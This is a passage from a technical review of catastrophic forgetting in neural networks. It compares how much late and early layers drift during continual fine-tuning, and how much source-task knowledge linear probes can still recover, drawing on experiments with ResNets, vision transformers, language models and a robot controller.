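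A more recent test in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) found that training the head first may only postpone the distortion. The network started with 20 of the 21 features it needed for a new task and had to learn the last one from 4,000 examples. Boursier and Flammarion measured distortion by refitting the output weights to the pretraining task and calculating the remaining error, much like a linear probe for forgetting.

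Training the head first distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The head initially gave the 20 old features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once the network started learning the missing feature, the head had to readjust, and the old features changed along with it.

Distortion almost disappeared when the head learned much faster than the backbone throughout training. In the theoretical version, the head adjusts instantly and the unused feature starts with tiny weights. The direction of a feature with weights of length r changes at a rate proportional to 1/r², so the unused feature can learn the new task before the others move noticeably. New learning therefore doesn't always require replacing old features, at least if the network has unused ones.

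The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large reduction on Living-17. Kumar and colleagues' proof that head-first training prevents distortion assumes perfect features, whereas Boursier and Flammarion deliberately left out a feature. A pretrained network facing a long stream of new classes probably lacks some of the features it needs, so training the head alone for five passes may protect it for a while but not indefinitely.

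### Why the head can't explain everything

These analyses explain how much the features entering the head change, but not why Layer 4 changes more than Layer 1. The linear model has only one backbone layer, and the formula from Ren and colleagues combines the whole backbone into K. In a deep network, the head's gradients pass through every layer, so a random head could disturb the early layers too.

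Late layers also drift most when there is no new head. In another experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues had networks sort CIFAR-100 images into broad categories, then changed the kinds of image within each category. For example, the vehicles could be bicycles in the first task and motorcycles in the second. The networks kept the same head and categories throughout, but their later stages still changed more than their earlier ones.

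A useful further control would be to give a pretrained network a new random head and train it again on its source task. Any drift would then come from the new head and the extra training, because the network would have no new classes to learn.

### When learning a new task changes old answers

Drift in the last layers doesn't always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues developed a simple model of when it does, in which all the features stay frozen after the first task and only the final weights keep learning. The network's output for image x is

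f(x) = Σ_μ θ_μ g_μ(x)

where g_μ(x) is the value of feature μ and θ_μ is its final weight. L′(x′) is the slope of the loss for a new image x′, meaning how fast the loss rises as the output for that image rises. One step of gradient descent on the new task changes each final weight by

Δθ_μ = −η Σ_x′ g_μ(x′) L′(x′)

Multiplying these changes by the features of an old image x gives the change in its output:

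Δf(x) = −η Σ_x′ Θ(x, x′) L′(x′), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′)

Θ is the feature overlap between two images, the same dot product that CKA uses but without centring. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change can't exceed the product of two lengths:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖L′‖

Θ(x) lists the old image's overlap with every new training image, and L′ lists the slopes of the loss for those images.

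Suppose an old image has the features (3, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss on one new image has a slope of −1 with respect to its output, so training raises that output. If the new image has the features (1, 3), the overlap (dot product) is 6, and one training step raises the old image's output by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If the new image has the features (−1, 3), the overlap is 0, and the old image's output doesn't change, however large the error on the new image.

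To test this, the researchers took a small network that had learned to tell cars from planes and rotated its features for cats and horses until they barely overlapped with those for cars and planes. Training on cats and horses then caused little or no forgetting, although the final weights still changed a lot.

They also extended the model to separate heads, with a trainable layer between the frozen features and the heads. The change in the old output is then also multiplied by the dot product of the two heads' weights. If those weights are perpendicular, the product is zero, so the layer beneath the heads can drift without changing the old output.

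Forgetting near the output is an assumption of the model, so the model can't explain why the last layers drift most. It also can't describe damage to the features, since it keeps them fixed.

### Why intermediate similarity is worst

If two tasks use completely different features, their overlap is 0 and nothing is forgotten. But a large overlap doesn't guarantee forgetting. An early version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* points out that when a model trains on the same task twice, the overlap is large but the second round only continues the original training.

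Forgetting requires both overlap and conflict between what the tasks need. If overlap were proportional to task similarity s, and conflict to 1 − s, their product would be proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0 at s = 0 and s = 1 and highest at s = 0.5. Real tasks may not follow this formula, but forgetting should still peak somewhere between the two extremes of similarity.

This could explain a puzzling pattern in the experiments. Networks that first learned to tell ships from trucks forgot less when the second task was planes and cars than when it was cats and horses. But when networks learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together, and then planes and cars, they forgot ships and trucks more than deer and dogs.

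Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on vehicles is not trained to represent animals differently from vehicles. All the new tasks then overlap strongly with the old one, and the slightly less similar task creates more conflict. A network trained on both animals and vehicles learns to separate them, so new vehicle classes interfere mainly with old vehicle classes.

The comparison was repeated with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on the first task.

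| First task | Second task | Loss on animals | Loss on artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Other animals | 8.9 ± 2.6 | |
| Animals | Artefacts | 18.3 ± 4.8 | |
| Artefacts | Other artefacts | | 28.8 ± 1.9 |
| Artefacts | Animals | | 37.2 ± 2.9 |
| Both | Other animals | 17.5 ± 1.9 | 15.3 ± 2.3 |
| Both | Other artefacts | 20.6 ± 3.1 | 23.3 ± 2.9 |

The first four rows clearly show less forgetting after a similar task. The last two show the reverse, but the differences are only two or three points, about the size of the uncertainties. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes more from the CIFAR-10 experiments, where it appeared in all three kinds of network, except for trucks in VGG.

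To measure similarity as the network represents it, the researchers defined the trace overlap:

trace overlap = Tr(Θ₁₂Θ₁₂ᵀ) / √(Tr(Θ₁₁Θ₁₁ᵀ) × Tr(Θ₂₂Θ₂₂ᵀ))

Θ₁₂ contains the overlaps between the images of the two tasks, and Θ₁₁ and Θ₂₂ contain the overlaps within each task. Trace overlap compares the same features on different images, unlike CKA, which compares different features on the same images. Adding an "other" class of miscellaneous images to the first task lowered the trace overlap with the second, and the network forgot less.

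They then varied the similarity between the tasks directly. After a network had learned two classes plus "other", they trained it on blends of images from the first task and a dissimilar second task, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Trace overlap rose steadily with the first task's share of the blend. Forgetting was worst when that share was about 10% to 20%, and milder when it was zero.

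The paper's formula and the chart's caption define the mixing fraction in opposite ways. The caption is more plausible, because under the formula, forgetting would be worst when 80% to 90% of the data came from the original task.

This supports a peak at intermediate similarity, though the peak is close to the dissimilar end. Most of the curve is weak evidence for the theory, because adding more of the first task's images also works like replay and should reduce forgetting anyway. Adding only a few made forgetting worse, which is stronger evidence because replay can't explain it. However, blended images are unusual inputs, and two natural tasks with the same trace overlap might interfere differently.

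## Does the same pattern appear in other networks and training methods?

The last layers drift most in many kinds of pretrained networks, including deeper convolutional networks and transformers trained on images or text. But this depends on what the network learned first and what it learns next, and in some networks the first layers also change a lot.

### ResNet-18s trained from scratch

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, used ResNet-18s and replay, as Boschini and colleagues did, but got a different result for the first stage. They trained the networks from random weights, without pretraining, on 100 ImageNet classes split into 20 tasks of five. They measured drift from the end of the first task onwards, using held-out images of its five classes.

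They also changed the normalisation steps to treat each image separately, so the networks kept no running averages and any drift had to come from the weights.

When Si and Qin compared each image's activations directly between checkpoints, the later stages changed faster than the earlier ones. CKA, which compares the relations between images, gave a different order. From one task to the next, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 in stages 2 to 4, with the deeper stages less stable, but only about 0.64 in stage 1, where it varied a lot between the ten networks. After 19 further tasks, it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 in stages 2 to 4. Stage 4's activations for individual images had therefore changed substantially, while the relations between images were largely preserved.

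Stage 1 may look more stable in the direct comparison because all images share a large pattern of activations, which CKA removes by centring. If every image in the four-image example also had a third feature fixed at 10, shrinking the first feature tenfold would leave each image's activations with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to their old values. CKA would still be 0.20.

It is unclear why stage 1 changed so much, though the upward bias in ordinary CKA can't be the reason. The networks had seen only five classes when the measurements began, so their early features may not have settled. Each task also started with a learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.01 in the experiment by Boschini and colleagues. In that experiment, the early stages changed a lot only in the network that started from random weights. Si and Qin's result therefore probably reflects training from scratch, so it is weak evidence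 against the usual pattern in pretrained networks.

Drift also depended on the training method. With Learning without Forgetting, the networks drifted gradually, and the later stages again changed faster. Elastic weight consolidation with a very strong penalty nearly froze the representations, but the networks then learned later tasks poorly.

Si and Qin also added to replay a penalty that kept the activations of stages 3 and 4 on first-task images close to their original values. A stronger penalty reduced drift without lowering accuracy on the first task, but the network learned new tasks less well. Boschini and colleagues' method also restrains activations, yet it improved accuracy. Perhaps features learned from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are more worth keeping than features learned from five classes.

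### Labels and changing objectives

*Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of image network, all pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet101 is a much deeper relative of the ResNet-18. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw on information from any other. Both had learned to classify labelled images. The third network, BEiT, is also a vision transformer, but its pretraining was self-supervised. It learned to predict the contents of hidden patches, so its training targets came from the images themselves.

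They then trained each network on five successive parts of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, using the same kind of objective as in its pretraining and no protection against forgetting. They measured the damage on CORe50, an object-recognition dataset that is closer to ImageNet than to iNaturalist.

CKA with the original network stayed high in the early layers of all three networks. In the final layers, it fell to low values in ResNet101 and the ViT but stayed high in BEiT. Cossu and colleagues present these scores as heat maps without numbers. They used a debiased estimator, so the bias in ordinary CKA is unlikely to explain the high scores in the early layers.

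The next table gives accuracy on CORe50 before and after training on the five parts of iNaturalist, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning the whole network on CORe50.

| Network | Training | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Labels | 82.50% → 22.01% | 94.72% → 74.35% |
| ViT, 12 layers | Labels | 91.90% → 48.25% | 90.56% → 77.42% |
| BEiT, 12 layers | Self-supervised | 52.75% → 52.51% | 90.15% → 86.46% |
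| ViT, 24 layers | Labels | 82.39% → 68.27% | 92.95% → 87.72% |
| BEiT, 24 layers | Self-supervised | 52.04% → 56.76% | 90.41% → 90.09% |

BEiT's linear probe started at 53%, so it had less room to drop than the others. But when fine-tuned, BEiT and the ViT, both 12-layer transformers, started at almost the same level, and BEiT lost about 4 points while the ViT lost 13. Architecture seems to matter less than training, since ResNet101 and the ViT both drifted late and forgot.

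Cossu and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining is mainly responsible, which fits the idea that late features are tied to the old classes. But the difference between BEiT and the classifiers could instead come from a change in what the networks had to output. BEiT predicts codes that a separate, fixed network assigns to each patch, so its set of possible outputs stayed the same, while the classifiers had to learn new species.

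The researchers also tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are pretrained to predict hidden words. After more training on the same task with scientific abstracts, CKA stayed high right up to the last layers, and RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets after fine-tuning fell only from 93.40% to 92.90%. But when they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify abstracts, two classes at a time, its final accuracy over all ten classes was 19.95%, about what it would score if it knew only the last pair. Self-supervised pretraining evidently didn't protect its output once the later training used labels. Part of that loss may again come from trouble choosing between tasks.

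Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite change, from labels to no labels, in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*. They took a 12-layer ViT pretrained to classify ImageNet and fine-tuned one copy to classify CIFAR-10 images and another to reconstruct them, which needs no labels. With classification, 1 − CKA was close to zero in the early layers and rose towards the end. With reconstruction, it was higher in every layer and again highest in the late layers.

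Removing the labels therefore doesn't prevent drift if the network has to learn a different kind of task. Together with BEiT's stability, this suggests that changing the objective matters at least as much as the labels.

Merlin and colleagues also found a sign of change in the first layers that CKA missed. For each layer of the pretrained network, they constructed altered images that produced nearly the same activations as the originals, then tested whether each pair still produced similar activations in the fine-tuned network. After fine-tuning for classification, the first layers had lost nearly as much of this similarity as the last ones, and layers around the fifth had lost the least. They suggest that the first layers were adapting to the new kind of image. The altered images are unusual inputs, though, so the layers may still have responded to ordinary photographs much as before.

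In the later layers, drift peaked early in fine-tuning and then partly reversed. Measuring only at the end of each task, as in the ResNet-18 experiment, could miss the largest drift.

### Early drift after pretraining on captioned images

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, studied a single round of fine-tuning rather than continual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several versions of the 12-layer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Some versions had been pretrained on up to 14 million labelled images. Others had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with captions, on either 400 million images collected by OpenAI or the two billion in the LAION-2B dataset. All had then been trained on the standard ImageNet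 classes before being fine-tuned on ImageNet-R.

The researchers measured CKA on ImageNet-R, ordinary ImageNet images and ImageNet-A, which differs from both. Deeper layers generally changed more, but the two versions pretrained on captions also changed markedly in their early layers.

The second fully connected layer of the sixth block, in the middle of the network, changed especially sharply. Hwang and colleagues froze this layer in the LAION-2B version to test whether it was responsible for the network's drop in accuracy, but freezing it made the drop larger. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on other variants of ImageNet by 38.1 points, while fine-tuning with the layer frozen lowered it by 50.1 points.

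Training settings also had a large effect. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the same version lost only 4.8 points. Its early drift might also be much smaller under those settings, so we can't yet conclude that pretraining on captions inevitably causes early drift.

### Language models and a robot controller

Drift in the late layers also appears in language models pretrained to predict the next piece of text. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B separately on six datasets for judging sentiment, answering questions or translating. CKA, computed on the activations for individual tokens, fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

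The researchers then estimated which connections the fine-tuned models relied on. They removed key information from the input, such as the words that conveyed sentiment, and used gradients to estimate how much the resulting change in each connection would affect the answer. As a check, they took the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects and replaced their activity with activity from the altered input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they did the same to 400 random connections.

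The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly related to causal importance. They directly compared importance with changes in attention, so their result is less conclusive about the late drift that CKA measures. They also measured importance for the new task, and a layer that contributes little to it could still have been essential for an old one.

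The researchers also tested interference between tasks by freezing the components that mattered for both tasks in a pair and fine-tuning the rest of the model on one of them. In all nine comparisons, the model performed better on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. Freezing other components might also have helped, so a comparison with randomly chosen ones would strengthen the evidence.

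*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot-control model called Pi0, trained with replay on sequences of ten simulated tasks. Pi0 has a vision encoder, a language model that combines images with instructions, and an "action expert" that computes movements. For each part, the researchers used CKA to compare the representation of a task just after Pi0 learned it with the representation at the end of the sequence. Drift is therefore measured from when each task was learned rather than from pretraining.

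In familiar scenes, all three parts drifted little and Pi0 forgot almost nothing. When the researchers altered the scenes, for example by changing the lighting or camera angle, the action expert drifted most and Pi0's success rates on earlier tasks collapsed. The vision encoder drifted hardly more than in familiar scenes, with a difference in CKA of at most 0.02, even though training could alter all its weights. Training changed the other two parts only through LoRA, a method that restricts updates to a small set of added weights.

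The result gives some support to the earlier suggestion that replay kept Layer 3 of the ResNet-18 stable on images from the stream but not on source images. But Ruiz and colleagues studied one model with one random seed and used different checkpoints to record the familiar and altered scenes. The action expert's features also contain random noise, so the size of its drift is uncertain.

### Larger networks and more pretraining data

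Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer studied how size affects forgetting in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022). They pretrained ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million labelled images, and then trained them on the two halves of CIFAR-10 used in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*.

A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first half while learning the second, but one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Larger pretrained ResNets also forgot less, but size brought no clear benefit to ResNets that started from random weights. When the researchers stopped training the pretrained networks early to match the accuracy of the randomly initialized ones, the pretrained networks still forgot less, so their advantage wasn't only due to learning the first half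 better.

More pretraining data helped too, although a sixteenth of ImageNet-21k was enough to limit the loss to about 3 points in a medium-sized transformer. The largest transformer, trained without replay on a stream of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, lost an average of only 1.8 points per task. Each task used about 100,000 training images, counting repeats, compared with 250,000 in the ResNet-18 experiment.

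One possible reason is that pretrained networks represent different classes with less overlap. In a ResNet101, the average trace overlap between classes from different halves was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 after pretraining. The overlap was even lower in larger pretrained networks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer didn't test whether this caused the reduction in forgetting.

They measured forgetting of the first new task, not of ImageNet-21k. A network could remember its first new task well and still lose much of what it learned in pretraining. Lower forgetting also doesn't imply that the last layers drifted less.

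Later evidence on scale is mixed. In an experiment by Cossu and colleagues, the 24-layer ViT forgot less than the 12-layer one, though its training was unstable. Li and colleagues found that attention changed much less in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B, but those two models differ in more than size, and the larger one trained for fewer passes over its data.

Hwang and colleagues found that more pretraining data can make the losses worse. They fine-tuned CLIP models with the same architecture on photographs of cars, then tested them on ordinary ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 43.9% in a model pretrained on 100 million images, but from 66.6% to 6.8% in one pretrained on two billion. The models pretrained only on labelled images didn't show this collapse. Among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, average accuracy on other ImageNet variants fell by 2.3 points for a small transformer,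 5.5 for a medium one and 2.1 for a large one, so size alone had no consistent effect.

These findings are compatible with those of Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, who pretrained on far fewer images, with labels, and measured a different loss. Scale can help a network retain new tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will keep its pretrained abilities.

### When the last layers drift most

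| Condition | Early layers | Last layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with labels, then new classes | Little drift | Much more drift | Cossu and colleagues; Merlin and colleagues |
| Self-supervised pretraining that continues on new data | Little drift | Little drift | Cossu and colleagues |
| Pretraining with labels, then image reconstruction | More drift than with classification | Most drift | Merlin and colleagues |
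| Pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned images, then fine-tuning on a small dataset | Marked drift | Most drift | Hwang and colleagues |
| No pretraining, with replay | Relations between images change a lot | Relations between images mostly persist | Si and Qin |
| Very strong penalty on changing weights | Almost no drift | Almost no drift | Si and Qin |

The usual pattern seems to require early features that already suit the new data and a new task that differs from the old one. Without useful early features, the first layers also have to change. If the task stays the same, the last layers may change little. A large pretraining dataset doesn't ensure stable early layers, especially when fine-tuning is aggressive. This account comes from comparing different experiments, none of which varied the early features and the task separately in the same network.

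## Does a drifted layer still hold the knowledge of the source task?

A drifted layer usually still holds much of what a new classifier would need to recognise the old classes, so a fall in output accuracy overstates how much knowledge the layer has lost. But much of what survives may be general knowledge that the network could have learned from the new tasks alone. The last layers of pretrained networks seem to lose a good deal of what made them useful for the source task, though how much they lose depends heavily on the later training.

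### The case that little is lost

Davari, Asadi and colleagues argue in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that features lose far less knowledge of an earlier task than the drop in output accuracy suggests. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment from *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, in which a network learns five classes and then the other five. Before and after the second task, they trained a new linear probe on each block of layers to recognise the first five classes.

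The table gives their results for the ResNet, with blocks numbered from the input. Ramasesh and colleagues had measured the CKA scores on their own networks.

| Block | Probe accuracy before the second task | Probe accuracy after it | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 | 0.78 |
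| 4 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 | 0.22 |

Output accuracy on the first five classes fell from about 85% to 63.64%. A new linear classifier on the last block recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 80.10% without any change to the backbone. The remaining loss was much smaller than the CKA of 0.22 suggested.

CKA didn't reliably show which layers had lost the most. One block of the VGG network lost 6.06 points at a CKA of 0.66, while block 4 of the ResNet lost only 1.08 points at a CKA of 0.31.

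The table is less reassuring about how much the last block adds to block 4. Before the second task, the last block's probe accuracy was 5.76 points higher than block 4's, but afterwards it was only 1.12 points higher. By this measure, the last block had lost about four-fifths of its contribution, and a probe on block 4 already achieved nearly all of the 80.10% accuracy.

These networks had no pretraining beyond the first five classes. In a second experiment, Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet as the source task, at 64×64 pixels, and then on small datasets of indoor scenes, birds (CUB) and flowers, in that order. Together, the three small datasets had 369 classes with an average of about 36 images each. After each task, they tested the network on ImageNet again, both with its old head and with a new linear probe.

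Output accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily over the stream, and probe accuracy fell much less. The paper shows this only in a chart but gives exact figures for a similar test, in which a VGG-16 learned a single new task with full-sized images. The network's output accuracy on ImageNet was 71.59% before that task. The table compares plain fine-tuning with Learning without Forgetting.

| New task | Method | Old head on ImageNet | New linear probe on ImageNet |
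|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Plain fine-tuning | 50.89% | 64.49% |
| Birds | Learning without Forgetting | 63.58% | 67.23% |
| Scenes | Plain fine-tuning | 53.56% | 66.39% |
| Scenes | Learning without Forgetting | 65.27% | 67.98% |

After plain fine-tuning on birds, the old head had lost 20.7 points, and a new head recovered 13.6 of them. Learning without Forgetting beat plain fine-tuning by about 12 points with the old head, but by under 3 points with a new probe. The method seems to have worked mainly by keeping the features and the old head matched.

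This is direct evidence about a source task, and it suggests that most of the knowledge survived. But the later training was gentle. The ResNet-18 experiment used a learning rate of 0.00001 and stopped training on each task once the network no longer improved on held-out data. The loss of 5 to 7 points after a single small dataset could also grow large over a long stream.

### Reading all the layers at once

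Ramasesh and colleagues found that a lot of information about the first task survives somewhere in the network. After training a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, they trained a linear classifier on the activations from all the network's layers to recognise the first five classes.

| Accuracy on the first five classes | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
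| Network's output after it | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear readout from all layers after it | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear readout from an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The readout recovered 93% of the ResNet's lost accuracy. The last row controls for the number of activations, because representing an image with many numbers can make classes easier to separate even if the network has learned nothing. An untrained ResNet reached only 42.0%, so this effect can't explain the recovery.

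The result doesn't show that the last layers kept their knowledge, because the classifier could use any layer. It gave most weight to the final layers before the second task and shifted weight towards earlier ones afterwards, which suggests that the final layers had become less useful. The comparison with the original 77.1% may also understate the loss, because that score came from a head that used only the final features. A readout from all the layers might have scored higher before the second task.

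Trivedi and Melwani (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* that forgetting is mainly a failure to reach knowledge the network still has. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, with no replay, and then probed each stage on the first task.

| Part of the network | Probe accuracy after the first task | Probe accuracy after all ten |
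|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Layer 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Layer 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Layer 4 | 61.6% | 46.8% |

Output accuracy on the first task fell to zero. Guessing among that task's ten classes would give 10%, so the network must have been assigning the task's images to classes from later tasks. The drop therefore reflects confusion between tasks as well as any damage to the features.

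The fall in Layer 4 from 61.6% to 46.8% is the more informative result, and it is hard to explain as a problem with the head. The high scores in Layers 1 and 2 are weak evidence of remembered knowledge. These layers did better than Layer 4 even when the network had just learned the task, so a linear probe could apparently get most of its accuracy from fairly basic features. Trivedi and Melwani don't report how well the probe does on an untrained network.

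They also froze the backbone and trained a new head, which reached 41.5%. This is almost the same test as probing, since both fit a linear classifier to frozen features, though they call it a stronger one. The gap between 41.5% and the probe's 46.8% may come from how they trained the two classifiers. They report that the new head recovered 75.7% of the original accuracy, using 54.8% as the original. Elsewhere in the paper the original accuracy is 63.0%, which would make the recovery 66%.

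A representation can change a great deal while a probe still works. Trivedi and Melwani compared the main directions of variation in the features before and after the later tasks and found an average angle of 79 degrees between them, close to a right angle. The old head relied on directions that the network now barely used, but a new classifier could still work with the new ones.

### How much of the gain is lost

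Hess and colleagues accept that probe accuracy falls much less than output accuracy, but argue that comparing the number of points lost is misleading. Before a network has trained on a task, its output accuracy on that task is no better than guessing, but its features may already be quite good because it learned to recognise shapes and textures from earlier tasks. Training on the task then improves the features less than the output, so the features have less to lose when the network forgets.

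They therefore divide the loss by what training on the task had added:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy after later tasks) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

The next table gives an invented example for a task with five classes.

| Measure | Before the task | Just after it | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
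| Linear probe | 70% | 86% | 72% | 14 | 87.5% |
| Output accuracy | 20% | 85% | 22% | 63 | 97% |

The output has lost more than four times as many points as the features have, but the two losses are similar as a share of what the task had added to each.

Hess and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s trained from random weights on 19 tasks of five classes each, drawn from MiniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For most tasks, both the features and the output lost nearly all of the gain from training on that task within a few further tasks. For the first few tasks, however, the features' loss levelled off well below 100% of the gain, most clearly for the first task, while the output went on to lose almost all of it.

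A relative measure can also mislead when training on a task barely improves probe accuracy. If accuracy rises from 84% to 86%, a later fall back to 84% counts as total forgetting, even though the network still recognises the classes almost as well as it did at its peak. Someone who wants to reuse the features would care more about the 84%. Relative forgetting is better suited to testing whether training on a particular task has had any lasting effect.

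Pretraining starts from random weights, so everything the network learns about photographs counts as gain when relative forgetting is measured. This includes edge detectors, which any later image task would maintain. Relative forgetting of the source task should therefore look like that of the first task in the stream, and the score could be moderate even if the network has lost nearly everything specific to the source classes.

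### Knowledge that other tasks can replace

The remaining accuracy on an old task could come from features that the network learned on that task and kept, or from features it learned on later tasks. A network trained on dogs and horses has probably learned features that help it recognize cats and deer, even if it has never seen either. The probing experiments on CIFAR-10 can't distinguish these two sources, because they include no network trained only on the second task.

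Hess and colleagues added this control. They trained a second network on the same stream with one task left out, then compared the two networks' probe accuracy on the missing task:

exclusion difference = probe accuracy with the task in the stream − probe accuracy with the task left out

They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with standard errors over five runs for two of the tasks.

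| Task left out | Difference just after the task | Difference after all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 23.4 ± 2.4 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Task 5 | 11.9 ± 1.0 | 2.3 ± 1.2 |
| Average of tasks 1 to 9 | 15.4 | 1.0 |

After the last task, a network that had trained on the first task separated that task's classes practically no better than a network that had never seen them. By the relative measure, this task had seemed the least forgotten in the features. The other 18 tasks could evidently also supply the knowledge that remained.

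All nine final differences were slightly positive, so a trace of each task may have survived, but the errors are too large to be sure. The final exclusion difference for the task tested stayed small even when the network replayed 100 stored images per class, which reduced forgetting in both the features and the head. Replay apparently helped the network learn features that suited many tasks, but preserved little of what it could learn only from one task's full data.

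This is the best evidence that features lose what they learned, but it may not apply to pretrained features. Each task had only five classes and about 2,500 training images, and the stream contained many similar photographs, so it could easily replace most of what one task had taught. A source task such as Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, so ten small tasks are less likely to replace everything it taught.

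There is some evidence that pretraining has a longer-lasting effect. In experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, copied features still helped networks after long further training. But the features that lasted may have been general rather than specific to the source task.

### Tests on pretrained networks

Hess and colleagues also ran their stream on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They probed it on the MiniImageNet tasks, whose classes were part of the source task because MiniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of source knowledge, although it covers only a tenth of the source classes.

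The pretrained features separated the classes well at the start but quickly lost this advantage during training. Probe accuracy then rose on each task as the network learned it and fell again afterwards, much as in the networks without pretraining. The paper gives these results only as a chart.

The researchers suggest that the original features suited the stream of tasks, but that no single five-class task could have produced them. Training on five classes does nothing to preserve features that distinguish the other 995. This would explain how a network can damage features that are useful for its future tasks.

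Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, found a clear loss in a larger test. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of 100. At several points they froze the backbone and trained a new classifier on the full ImageNet training set, so that a poorly trained classifier wouldn't obscure what the features contained.

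With plain fine-tuning, the new classifier's accuracy on all 1,000 classes fell from 60.4% before the stream to 52.2% after it. The features got worse overall even though the network had since trained on 500 more classes. Training a backbone on all 1,000 classes together gave 70.8%, so the extra classes could have raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

Accuracy on the first 500 classes, which serve as the source task here, also dropped significantly after the first new group. CKA on these classes was fairly high in the early layers and much lower in the late ones. The network had some protection that an ordinary pretrained network lacks, because the replay buffer held 20 images of every earlier class, including the first 500.

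The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy gap comes from the features and how much from the head. With its own head, the fine-tuned network scored 31.5% at the end, which is 39.3 points below the network trained on everything together. Retraining the head recovered 20.7 points. The other 18.6 points reflect weaker features, so the two problems contributed about equally here.

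Cossu and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy fell sharply in a ResNet101, which also suggests that a drifted layer can lose knowledge. They didn't test the source task, but a mismatch with an old head can't explain the drop, because each probe was new.

### Misaligned heads and fading features

Researchers still disagree about how much of the damage a new head can repair. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023), Anthes, Thorat and colleagues attribute the largest part of the accuracy loss to misalignment between features and head, and conclude that only a small part of the information is irrecoverably lost.

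*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, the fall in output accuracy, from deep forgetting, the fall in linear-probe accuracy. In its experiments with ResNets and vision transformers, a small replay buffer was enough to prevent most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting shrank slowly as the buffer grew and disappeared only when it held nearly all the old data.

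They attribute this to how the head learns from a few stored images. By the end of training, the stored images of a class lie very close together in feature space, while unseen images of the same class remain spread out. Many boundaries separate the stored images of different classes perfectly, so the head can learn one that puts some unseen images in the wrong class. The features would support a better boundary, but the stored images contain too little information for the head to learn it.

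Old classes with no stored images fare worse. Soon after a new task begins, their average features lose nearly all their component in the directions that separate the current classes. In this respect they look just like classes that the network has never seen. What still distinguishes them lies in directions that current training ignores, and weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks the weights a little at each step, slowly erodes it:

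average feature after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × average feature at the start

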